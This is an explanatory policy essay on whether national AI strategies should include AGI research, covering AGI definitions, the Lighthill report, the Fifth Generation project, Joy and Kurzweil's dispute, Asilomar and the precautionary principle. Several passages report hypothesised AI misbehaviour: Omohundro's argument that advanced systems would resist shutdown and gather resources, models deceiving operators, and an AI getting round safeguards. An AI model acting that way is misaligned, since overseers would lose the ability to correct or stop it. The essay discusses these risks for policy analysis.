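# Should a National AI Strategy Include Research on Artificial General Intelligence? The Precautionary Case, the Case Against Exclusion, and What Governments Have Done

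## What it means to include or exclude AGI research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work, across fields, about as well as people can. The term also names a small research field, and building AGI is the stated goal of some of the largest AI companies. A national AI strategy is a government document that sets aims, funding, rules and institutions for AI. A government writing one can ignore AGI, fund it, study its dangers or try to stop it.

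The argument for excluding AGI research is that nobody knows how a system as capable as people would behave and the worst outcomes could be irreversible, so a government should not wait for proof of danger before it acts. Kelly and Martin, in their 2025 essay *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, base this reasoning on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty about a serious harm does not excuse inaction. They see a "non-trivial possibility" that AGI could threaten humanity's existence, and they think this is enough to require action now. But the action they call for is global governance of the research, so a government could accept their premise and still include AGI research in its strategy.

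The opposing argument is that a country that excludes AGI research gives up the benefits of that research, the knowledge gained from doing it, and influence over what other countries build. Wallsten, Lam and Lovin (2025), in *TPI Comments on Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, told the US government to "beware the precautionary principle" in AI policy generally and to weigh potential harms rationally instead. A Washington Examiner opinion column, *The US must step up its artificial general intelligence game*, makes the point about influence more bluntly, urging the United States to do more because its lead in AI is shrinking as AGI looks closer.

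### What counts as AGI

Before a government can ban or fund AGI, it has to define AGI, and the published definitions cover different systems. One of the best known is in OpenAI's charter, which *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a parliament banned such systems in those words, lawyers could dispute which work counts, how much of it is "most", and whether a system that waits for instructions is autonomous. The ban might even exempt a program that reasoned better than every living scientist but could not lay bricks or nurse a patient, since a good part of the economy is physical work.

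*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI, without reference to the economy, as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests AI systems on ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, using tasks adapted from human tests. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

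A funding line based on this definition would pay for work on memory but not robotics, because the definition deliberately excludes physical skills. A ban on systems that score 100% would not have covered GPT-5, which scored well below that. Lowering the threshold to 90% would create another problem, because a system could reach 90% with no lasting memory at all, a condition the paper proposing the definition compares to amnesia. A drafter would also have to decide whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted, a question that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises.

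Some definitions depend much less on breadth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable held in the US Capitol in September 2025, where one speaker defined AGI as a system able to "automate the process of automation", meaning one that greatly speeds up AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for an AI that runs all of AI research without people, and think it could arrive before or after AGI. A ban on Recursive AI would cover a system that could do this even if it knew no history and could not follow a film.

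Researchers disagree about how many levels a scale of AI generality should have. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "Levels of AGI" framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorts systems by breadth into only two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this split and propose five levels, the highest of which covers the full range of human cognitive tasks. A legislator using a scale like theirs would have to decide which level counts as AGI.

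Governments could instead regulate an input, such as the computing power (compute) used to train a system. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that officials can observe inputs more easily than abilities. They still call the method crude, because the amount of compute does not determine what a system can do and developers can stay just under a threshold.

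Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Even a perfect definition of AGI would miss some of what worries governments, because an AI that can design a pandemic pathogen or run a cyber campaign against a power grid might come well before AGI.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. (The US executive branch uses "super intelligence" differently, as its official name for all AI since September 2026.) People often confuse superintelligence with AGI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Musser distinguishes them by comparing a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which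 were general but barely articulate. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with those early language models, in which case a ban on AGI would also ban ordinary chatbots.

Despite this vagueness, some people have announced that AGI is here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", but in the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (news report quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's results are still strong. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard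 set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisation that runs the test had already cautioned that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Lawmakers also use the term without defining it. Congress used "artificial general intelligence" four times in Section 1535 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces. The definitions clause covers only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". This gap does little harm because the section only sets up a committee to study and plan, but it would probably be fatal to a criminal prohibition.

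### A field of study and a thing to build

The researchers who openly took up AGI did so when it was bad for their careers. Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers, told Musser that people who talked about building real thinking machines were then considered nutcases. The field now has a learned society, a journal and a conference series. AGI research need not produce a machine. For instance, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe devised a way to measure general intelligence that scores an agent across automatically generated environments and allows for agents that think at different speeds. A ministry could fund such work from a small grants budget.

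Building AGI is different from researching it. In January 2025, at the White House launch of a data-centre project called Stargate, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump to expect AGI within his term. The project needs land, chips and power, but its backers have little need for a theory of what general intelligence is.

A person can support the study of AGI without wanting researchers to pursue it as a goal. Margaret Mitchell, Eryk Salvaggio and Borhane Blili-Hamelin, whom Hendrix interviewed, helped write a paper that asks AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their "north star". Mitchell argues that a vague goal creates an illusion of agreement and sidelines work with a clear purpose, such as technology that assists disabled people. Blili-Hamelin nonetheless found many of the scholarly accounts of AGI thoughtful. A government that listened to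 these critics might fund the scholarship without making AGI an aim, so a proposal to exclude "AGI research" ought to specify whether it means scholarship about AGI or efforts to build it.

### What a national strategy can do

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 in preparation. They read 74 of them closely and found support for national AI research in 71. In the European Union, 24 of the 27 member states have a national AI strategy, according to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*.

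National AI strategies promote AI almost by definition. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts a document as an AI strategy only if it states the aim of supporting AI's development while maximising the benefits to society. A document meant only to stop AI would not qualify, so a search for outright prohibitions would also need to cover statutes and treaties.

A strategy can commit a government to funding research, buying and allocating compute, and training people. It can also promise regulation, tests of AI systems, and negotiations with other countries. Faveri and Bhasin find that newer plans give more weight to compute, data under national control, safety frameworks and the supply of skilled people. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found that 65% of strategies include international collaboration among their objectives and 45% include national security.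 Canada already has a new strategy, *AI for All*, which the OECD lists as launched in June 2026 under the headings of trust, opportunity and sovereignty.

These instruments differ in how strongly they affect AGI research. Private companies drive most frontier work, so a government that removes AGI from its grant programmes withdraws its own support without stopping anyone. To stop the work, it has to regulate and, because developers can move abroad, probably negotiate with other countries too. People call both policies "exclusion", but they have very different drawbacks. A government that declines to fund AGI research gives up some knowledge and influence but needs no precise definition of it, whereas a ban requires a definition that will hold up in court and inspectors who can recognise violations.

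### Capability research, safety research and monitoring

Public funding for AGI research could pay for capability research, safety research or monitoring, which are quite different. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example by giving a model a lasting memory so that it keeps learning after its training ends. GPT-5 scored zero on this kind of memory, so a developer would have reason to work on it. Safety research aims to make systems understood, reliable and controllable, for example by looking for ways to detect that a model is deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown. Governments use monitoring to find out what existing systems can do and how quickly that is changing, as Britain's AI Security Institute does when it evaluates companies' models.

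The categories of AGI research overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. An evaluator testing whether a model could attack a power grid has to get the best possible performance out of it, which takes a capability researcher's skill. Monitoring also depends on AI companies. Sarma and colleagues regard the share of AI research done by AI itself as the most telling sign of rapid progress to come, and they suggest that planners who assume a slow approach to AGI should revise their assumptions if that share passes half. The companies' laboratories are best placed to measure it, but each has commercial reasons to keep the figure private.

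### Six ways to treat AGI

A strategy's treatment of AGI depends on which of these activities the government funds, allows or forbids, and why. Opponents of exclusion often argue that a strategy should not exclude AGI research on precautionary grounds, and the last column of the table applies that claim.

| Treatment | What the government does | Usual reason | Does the claim rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
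| Silence | Does not mention AGI; general AI funds may still pay for work towards it | None given | No |
| Exclusion as infeasible | Leaves AGI out of its aims and funding | AGI is impossible, incoherent or too far off | No |
| Exclusion as dangerous | Leaves AGI out of its aims and funding, or forbids the work | Possible catastrophe | Yes |
| Study of its risks only | Pays for safety research and monitoring, and for no capability research | Danger, or companies already fund the rest | Only if danger is why it withholds the money |
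| Research under conditions | Allows or funds capability research within set limits | Precautions can make the danger acceptable | No, unless nobody could meet the conditions |
| Adoption as a national aim | Names AGI as a goal and puts money, compute and people behind it | Benefits, knowledge, influence | No, but the claim does not require it either |

When a national strategy doesn't mention AGI, it is hard to tell whether it excludes AGI research. The Millennium Project (2023) observed that the term does not appear in China's Next Generation AI plan, but a plan can omit the word and still fund much of the work. Excluding AGI research as infeasible was easier to defend a year ago. In December 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) could still recommend humility on the ground that no one knew whether AGI was possible. After Astra, it is difficult to argue that AGI is too far off. The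 argument that the concept is too incoherent has held up better, and Brockman's own description gives it some support.

Aguirre (2025) makes the case for excluding AGI research as dangerous, in a long essay with a chapter headed "How to not build AGI" followed by one on what to do instead. The committee under Section 1535 comes close to the study row. It must forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. But it must also plan for the Defense Department's own adoption of such systems, which goes beyond studying risks. Kelly and Martin's essay on the blog Opinio Juris describes a common proposal for placing conditions on AGI research, which is to confine it to secure sites cut off from outside networks, like the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

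### Why "do not exclude it" is weaker than "build it"

People who say a government should build AGI are defending a single policy, the one in the last row of the table. They have to show that AGI is worth having, that the risks are tolerable, and that public money should go there before it goes to hospitals. People who say a government should not exclude AGI research on precautionary grounds need to show only that possible catastrophe, under uncertainty, is not a good enough reason to leave it out. They can still support leaving it out for other reasons, such as that the country has no compute to spare or that the concept of AGI makes no sense.

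The claim therefore rejects danger as a reason to exclude AGI research, whether by refusing to fund it or by banning it. It conflicts with only some policies in the study-only row, depending on the reason behind them. Suppose two ministries have identical budgets, and each pays for safety research and testing but not for capability research. The first leaves out capability research because companies already spend more on it than the ministry ever could, while the second thinks the work too dangerous for public money. The claim contradicts only the second ministry's position. Conditions on research can be similarly hard to classify. A rule that AGI work take place in a secure laboratory permits research, but a rule that developers first prove that no catastrophe can follow would permit none, and so amounts to exclusion.

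The claim also doesn't settle how fast to go. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the dangerous one, because states cannot tell how close their rivals are, so a quicker and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries that race cut corners on safety and security. One could reject exclusion and agree with either of them. Many participants in the Capitol roundtable held roughly this kind of middle position. They wanted the US government to plan for AGI and build its own capacity to test advanced systems, but they were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI".

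## 1973 to 2008: general AI loses state support, and the first calls to give it up

Governments turned away from general AI because they expected it to fail, long before officials worried that it might be dangerous. In 1971 Brian Flowers, who chaired Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, wanted an outsider's view of AI. Grant applications were growing, and the leading groups wanted expensive American computers. Flowers chose Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that Lighthill was paid £12.60 a day for 39 days' work, and that the council gave him early guidance.

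### The Lighthill report

Lighthill's survey, published with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to build machines that take over specific jobs, such as reading typed characters or working out a molecule's structure from laboratory data. Category C used computer models to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between them, which Lighthill also called "building robots". It covered programs and devices that mimicked human abilities, such as using language or solving common-sense problems, but did no useful job. This category included research on general intelligence.

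Lighthill found modest achievements in A and C but condemned B. He thought B could be justified only by what it contributed to the other two, and he saw too little of that. His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has *n* options at each step and looks *r* steps ahead faces *n* to the power *r* possible paths, so 10 options and 10 steps make ten billion. Faster computers barely help, because each further step multiplies the work by ten. The programs that got round this relied on detailed knowledge of one narrow problem, which people had built in. After some 25 years of effort, chess programs played like a decent county club amateur, and even that depended on scoring rules that people had written. Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

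Lighthill's forecast was right for the period it covered. Some of his correspondents had told him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, but nobody built one in the twentieth century. However, he refused to base any research decision on speculation about what might come after 2000, and a funder who follows that rule will never pay for work that needs thirty years. He also did not consider what would happen if the work succeeded. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Lighthill lists among the people whose writings or comments he used, had argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Lighthill's survey does not mention this worry about control.

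The critics first objected to Lighthill's map of the field. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, renamed category B "basic research" and gave it its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not any animal or factory uses them. John McCarthy of Stanford, one of AI's founders, agreed, complaining in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the three categories had no place for the field's main scientific activity. He also pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test a theory of flight and not as ends in themselves. He also protested that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their views, although the American effort was at least twenty times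 the size of Britain's. Agar notes that Michie himself had drawn nearly the same map for the same council in the 1960s, with a question mark on the bridge.

Lighthill's critics had the stronger case that category B was a real science, but a weaker one that it was making progress. Sutherland thought much of the British work was about seven years behind the American laboratories, and advised against immediately spending a sum like £1 million on it. McCarthy called AI "only moderately successful" and lost a £250 bet that chess programs would improve more by 1978 than they did. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly sided with Lighthill, still thought it would be disastrous either to cut off AI's funding or to give it privileged access to money. He wrote that the label "AI" did not refer to "anything definite enough to have a coherent policy about".

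The council's funding followed Lighthill's advice. Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019), who arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, blames the report for drastic cuts across the world. That is probably too strong, since Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, describes a collapse of confidence that lasted a decade in Britain but was milder in the United States. Howe also writes that the founders of AI research at Edinburgh had been quarrelling for years, and that the council commissioned Lighthill's review because it had heard about the quarrels. After its own review in 1974, the university merged most of its AI groups into a single department and moved Michie into a separate unit.

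Work there continued on a small scale, and some of it was very good, including David Warren's version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Substantial funding returned in 1983 with the government's Alvey programme, and the department's academic staff grew from 4 to 15. By then "expert systems", programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, had begun to sell. So the state was now funding something close to category A, and general intelligence was still not the aim.

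### Japan and the United States spend heavily

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, by contrast, launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year campaign to build a machine that could, as the Los Angeles Times (1989) summed up the publicity, think, talk and respond to voice commands. The engineering aim was narrower. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, from ICOT, the institute that ran the work, describes computers that draw logical inferences from large stores of knowledge, using many processors at once. ICOT built them around logic programming. Howe credits a strong influence on that choice to Edinburgh's Prolog, which came from a department that Britain had nearly given up on.

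Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million. The project produced working parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and a theorem-proving program that ICOT reports ran 220 times faster when spread over 256 processors. ICOT declared the project a success when it closed in March 1993. But according to Tech Monitor, the ministry admitted missing the goal of computers that reason through problems as people do, and most of the companies involved built only one-off prototypes. A *New York Times* report of June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, attributes this to the computer industry having moved in another direction during the ten years and to Japanese manufacturers not wanting the technology. The government offered the software free to anyone, including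 foreigners.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend the project by arguing that its goal was basic research for the benefit of the international community, not industrial competitiveness. Giving away the software fits that account better than the manufacturers' disappointment does. According to the same newspaper report, the project trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, though Ishikawa counts only about a hundred young engineers who worked on it.

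The announcement had its largest effect abroad. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, argues that it set off a worldwide contest lasting more than a decade. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing programme in 1983. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, treats the programme as the American answer to Japan. It cost about $1 billion over ten years, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA wanted to demonstrate machine intelligence in three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy. The vehicle became able to follow roads at low speed, but it never became the battlefield scout the army had hoped for. By the end of the 1980s DARPA had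 dropped it and shifted the programme's emphasis to fast parallel computers, which were more successful.

These cases are poor evidence that a state should never back general AI. Both big programmes relied heavily on rules and logic written by people, while today's systems came from neural networks, which learn from data. The programmes failed as large bets on one method, and a government that spread the same money over many small groups would have run a different risk.

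They are also weak evidence about what a country loses by leaving a field out, because Britain cut a small community that was already behind. The best example of a loss is Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate in Edinburgh in the 1970s, had trouble finding funding for neural-network research in Britain, and left for California. He later did some of the work on which modern AI is based, and he could do it because other countries were still funding the field.

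The British case is also a limited guide to what happens when a government excludes a field as dangerous. Britain left the field out because it seemed hopeless, so it had a reason to come back when the field started to work, and it did so within ten years. A government that had excluded the field as dangerous would have seen the same success as a reason to stay away.

### A field with a name and little public money

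Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, but hardly anyone else adopted it. He meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain and could replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. He warned that such systems, along with molecular manufacturing, would upset the balance between armed states.

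The term caught on after it was coined a second time, independently. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel needed a title for a collection of papers on AI that was not confined to one task, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the collection under that name in 2007. Some of the contributors had already met at a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the first full conference was held at the University of Memphis in March 2008.

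Most of these people worked in universities or very small companies, and no government had a programme for AGI under that name. The nearest thing was probably CALO, a five-year project that DARPA funded from 2003, in which some 300 researchers tried to build an office assistant that learned from its user. CALO needed many abilities in one system, but DARPA wanted a useful assistant, not a theory of general intelligence. Apple's Siri grew out of CALO.

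A paper at the Memphis conference also warned of danger. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself from being switched off and to gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. He thought designers had to understand these tendencies to counter them, but he did not propose stopping the research.

### Joy's case for relinquishment, and Kurzweil's reply

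By then Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had already proposed stopping work on general AI. His article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, discussed genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together. By robotics he meant machines as intelligent as people, which he thought possible by about 2030.

Joy contrasted the new technologies with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, so states could keep some control of it. The new technologies would mainly require knowledge, which small groups or even individuals could acquire. Their products might also copy themselves, so the damage from one accident or attack could keep spreading. Joy also feared that people would come to depend on intelligent machines so completely that they could no longer turn them off, or would lose out to them in competition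 for resources. He judged defensive shields either unworkable or as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that the remaining option was "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy knew this would be hard to enforce. He pointed to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as proof that countries can give up a technology, and suggested similar inspections, backed by a scientists' oath to refuse dangerous work. Inspectors would have to examine private companies on a scale nobody had tried, and he accepted that this would conflict with trade secrets and privacy.

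Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, answered him in essays and then at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He accepted most of the dangers but objected to giving up whole fields of research. He argued that this would mean losing the cures for disease and relief from poverty he expected from the same work. It would also be close to impossible short of a totalitarian state, because progress comes from thousands of small, harmless-looking steps in many laboratories. And a ban would drive the work underground, where the people least bothered by ethics would do it while responsible scientists lost the expertise to build defences. Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment of particular dangerous things, such as machines able to replicate in the wild. The two men could agree on limits that narrow, and in October 2005 they wrote a joint *New York Times* article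 attacking the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

The history of biological weapons supports part of Kurzweil's reply. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that Joy admired, then secretly enlarged its germ-weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992. But the Soviet programme had a state's resources, and how far AI research could continue in secret depends on the resources it needs. In 2000 a reader could imagine a few programmers doing it in a basement. A project on the scale of Stargate is much harder to hide, although a ban that relies on projects being large would weaken if later methods needed less computing.

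Kurzweil's argument is also least convincing on AGI. He modelled defence on the fight against computer viruses, in which defenders keep up with attackers. But he conceded that no purely technical safeguard could be relied on against an AI with hostile aims, because a greater intelligence would find a way round measures designed by a lesser one. He put his hope in the values that society passes on to its machines. The case against a ban therefore rests on the benefits and the difficulty of enforcement, and offers little assurance about safety.

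### Asilomar, 1975

Advocates of restraint often cite a pause that biologists imposed on themselves, while Kurzweil cited the guidelines that followed it as evidence that a field can manage its dangers without a broad ban. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Other recombinant work could continue, and as far as anyone knows researchers kept to the request.

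The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with rules. They sorted experiments into four levels of estimated risk and matched each to a level of containment. This combined physical measures, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed facilities, with the use of weakened strains of bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976 and began relaxing them in the late 1970s, as experience suggested the early fears had been excessive. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the whole episode was a mistake.

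Asilomar is a better precedent for a narrow, temporary halt to AGI research than for relinquishing it. The biologists could name the experiments they were putting off, whereas a halt to AGI research would first require a definition of AGI. They could also use weakened bacteria that would die if they escaped, a safeguard with no obvious counterpart in AI, since a copied model works as well on someone else's computers as on its owner's. The organisers had also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting never had to deal with rivals who wanted the dangerous result.

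The biologists were also unusual in that almost all of them worked in universities or public institutes. Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, was not founded until 1976. A government could therefore enforce the guidelines by threatening to withhold grants. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg advised scientists in publicly funded institutions to agree on rules with the public as early as possible because, he wrote, it is too late once company researchers dominate a field.

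## From 1992: what the precautionary principle says about research

The biologists at Asilomar held back experiments that nobody had shown to be dangerous. In June 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro wrote a general version of that reasoning into the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Principle 15 of the declaration is the standard weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective action to protect the environment.

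The best-known strong version dates from 1998, when about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, from the American advocacy group Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established how the harm would occur. It also places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent instead of the public.

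The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, breaks every such rule into a harm condition (how bad the threat must be), a knowledge condition (how strong the evidence must be) and a remedy.

| Part | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment |
| Knowledge condition | A threat, without full scientific certainty | A threat, even if some causes and effects remain unproven |
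| Remedy | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |

### Applying the two versions to AGI

Both texts concern health and the environment, so anyone who applies them to AGI is arguing by analogy. By that analogy, AGI meets Rio's harm condition, because human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would be serious and irreversible. A government that accepts Rio cannot refuse to test advanced models, or put off inspecting laboratories, solely because nobody has proved the danger. It can still refuse to ban AGI research because a ban would cost too much or would not work, since Rio requires measures to be cost-effective but does not specify which ones to take.

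Wingspread sets no minimum severity of harm, so it would also cover a chatbot that gives poor medical advice. Its burden of proof could amount to a ban on AGI research, depending on what developers have to prove. A company could perhaps show that a planned model will be no more capable than models already in use, but nobody knows how to show that a future AGI could never escape human control. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a misconception that proponents of an activity must prove its safety with absolute certainty. They have to meet some threshold of proof, but Wingspread does not set one.

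Putting the burden of proof on developers also changes what they try to find out. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, whom the encyclopedia cites, argues that a company has a reason to investigate harm if it must demonstrate safety, but may choose not to look if it can operate until someone proves harm. This is a good argument in the case of AGI because companies hold much of the evidence.

Regulators can also build precaution into how they read evidence. Toxicologists often set a safe dose for people by dividing the dose that animals tolerate by 100. An AI regulator could similarly tighten controls well before a model reached a dangerous level of ability, but it would need a measure of that ability as dependable as a dose in milligrams.

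The wording closest to a ban predates the 1992 Rio Declaration. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2002) traces the first international recognition of a strong version of the precautionary principle to the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities "should not proceed" when their potential adverse effects "are not fully understood". Read literally, this would immediately halt AGI research and most work on new medicines.

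### Sunstein's objection that the strong version forbids everything

Sunstein accepts the weak version but objects to a rule that requires regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this rule gives no guidance because regulation creates possible risks too, so a government that followed it consistently could neither allow a possibly dangerous activity nor restrict it.

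Some of the risks of regulation come from lost benefits. Slow approval of new drugs protects patients from badly tested ones, but other patients die of diseases that the drugs would have treated. Regulation can also push people towards a dangerous substitute, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. Regulation also costs money, which may affect health because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Published estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, so a rule costing $200 million might cause as many as 30 deaths. Sunstein does not endorse any of these figures, but his argument requires only that they might be right, because a possible harm is enough under the strong version of the precautionary principle.

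The same reasoning applies to AGI. A government that bans the research might delay a treatment for cancer or leave the work to less careful developers, so the strong version of the principle would forbid the ban as well as the research.

But Sunstein's argument relies on counting every possible harm. Most formulations of the principle apply only to severe dangers, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. If only a threat of extinction triggers the principle, a slower search for cancer drugs does not, and a government can ban AGI research without contradiction.

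In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) revive the objection and apply it to catastrophic risks. They argue that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a global pandemic, so doing without it could also be catastrophic. That is possible, but the danger of going without AGI is not obviously equal to the danger of AGI itself. A ban on AGI would make a pandemic worse only if AGI would have stopped it and vaccines, disease surveillance and narrower AI would not.

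Sunstein also has a psychological explanation for the principle's appeal. People feel losses more than missed gains, and vivid dangers come to mind more easily than dull ones. Runaway AI is a vivid danger, and Wallsten and colleagues, in their 2025 submission to the US government, complain that science fiction hinders rational discussion. However, Sunstein accepts that people can also be unrealistically optimistic and officials short-sighted, which would lead a government to neglect a danger that has not yet materialised.

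### Gardiner's conditions for planning around the worst case

In *Ethics and climate change* (2010), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner concedes that a completely open-ended precautionary principle may be vulnerable to objections like Sunstein's. He therefore limits it to cases where extreme caution is reasonable. For these he recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

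Without limits, maximin can be absurd. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the option with 7 and 6, which sacrifices a chance of 15 in order to avoid getting 5 instead of 6. Gardiner borrows his limits from the political philosopher John Rawls. A government may use maximin if:

- it lacks reliable information about probabilities;
- it cares little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures;
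- the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes.

In his original 2006 proposal he also required the threats to be realistic.

The condition about probabilities looks easy to meet for AGI. Wallsten and colleagues write that there are no reliable estimates of either the cost or the probability of existential threats from AI. They mean this as a reason to avoid precautionary rules, but for Gardiner it is part of the case for using one. They also call these events "very low-probability", which is hard to know without a reliable estimate. Kelly and Martin, however, cite a 2022 survey in their Opinio Juris essay in which many respondents put the existential risk from AGI as high as 10%. Gardiner discusses the same problem in climate science, where many official probabilities come from expert judgement. Such numbers remove the uncertainty only for people who trust them. Surveys about AGI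 deserve less trust than climate projections, because no established theory connects the design of an AI system to the chance of a catastrophe.

However, better forecasts might not remove the case for caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better justified by aversion to risk than by aversion to unknown probabilities. Someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes would still do so after learning the exact odds.

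The requirement that a threat be realistic excludes imaginary catastrophes. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement". A threat without a track record can still be plausible if there is a reasoned account of how it would come about, such as Omohundro's argument about systems that resist being switched off. Sceptics think the AGI threat fails the requirement, but a government can doubt Omohundro's account and still regard the threat as realistic enough to plan for.

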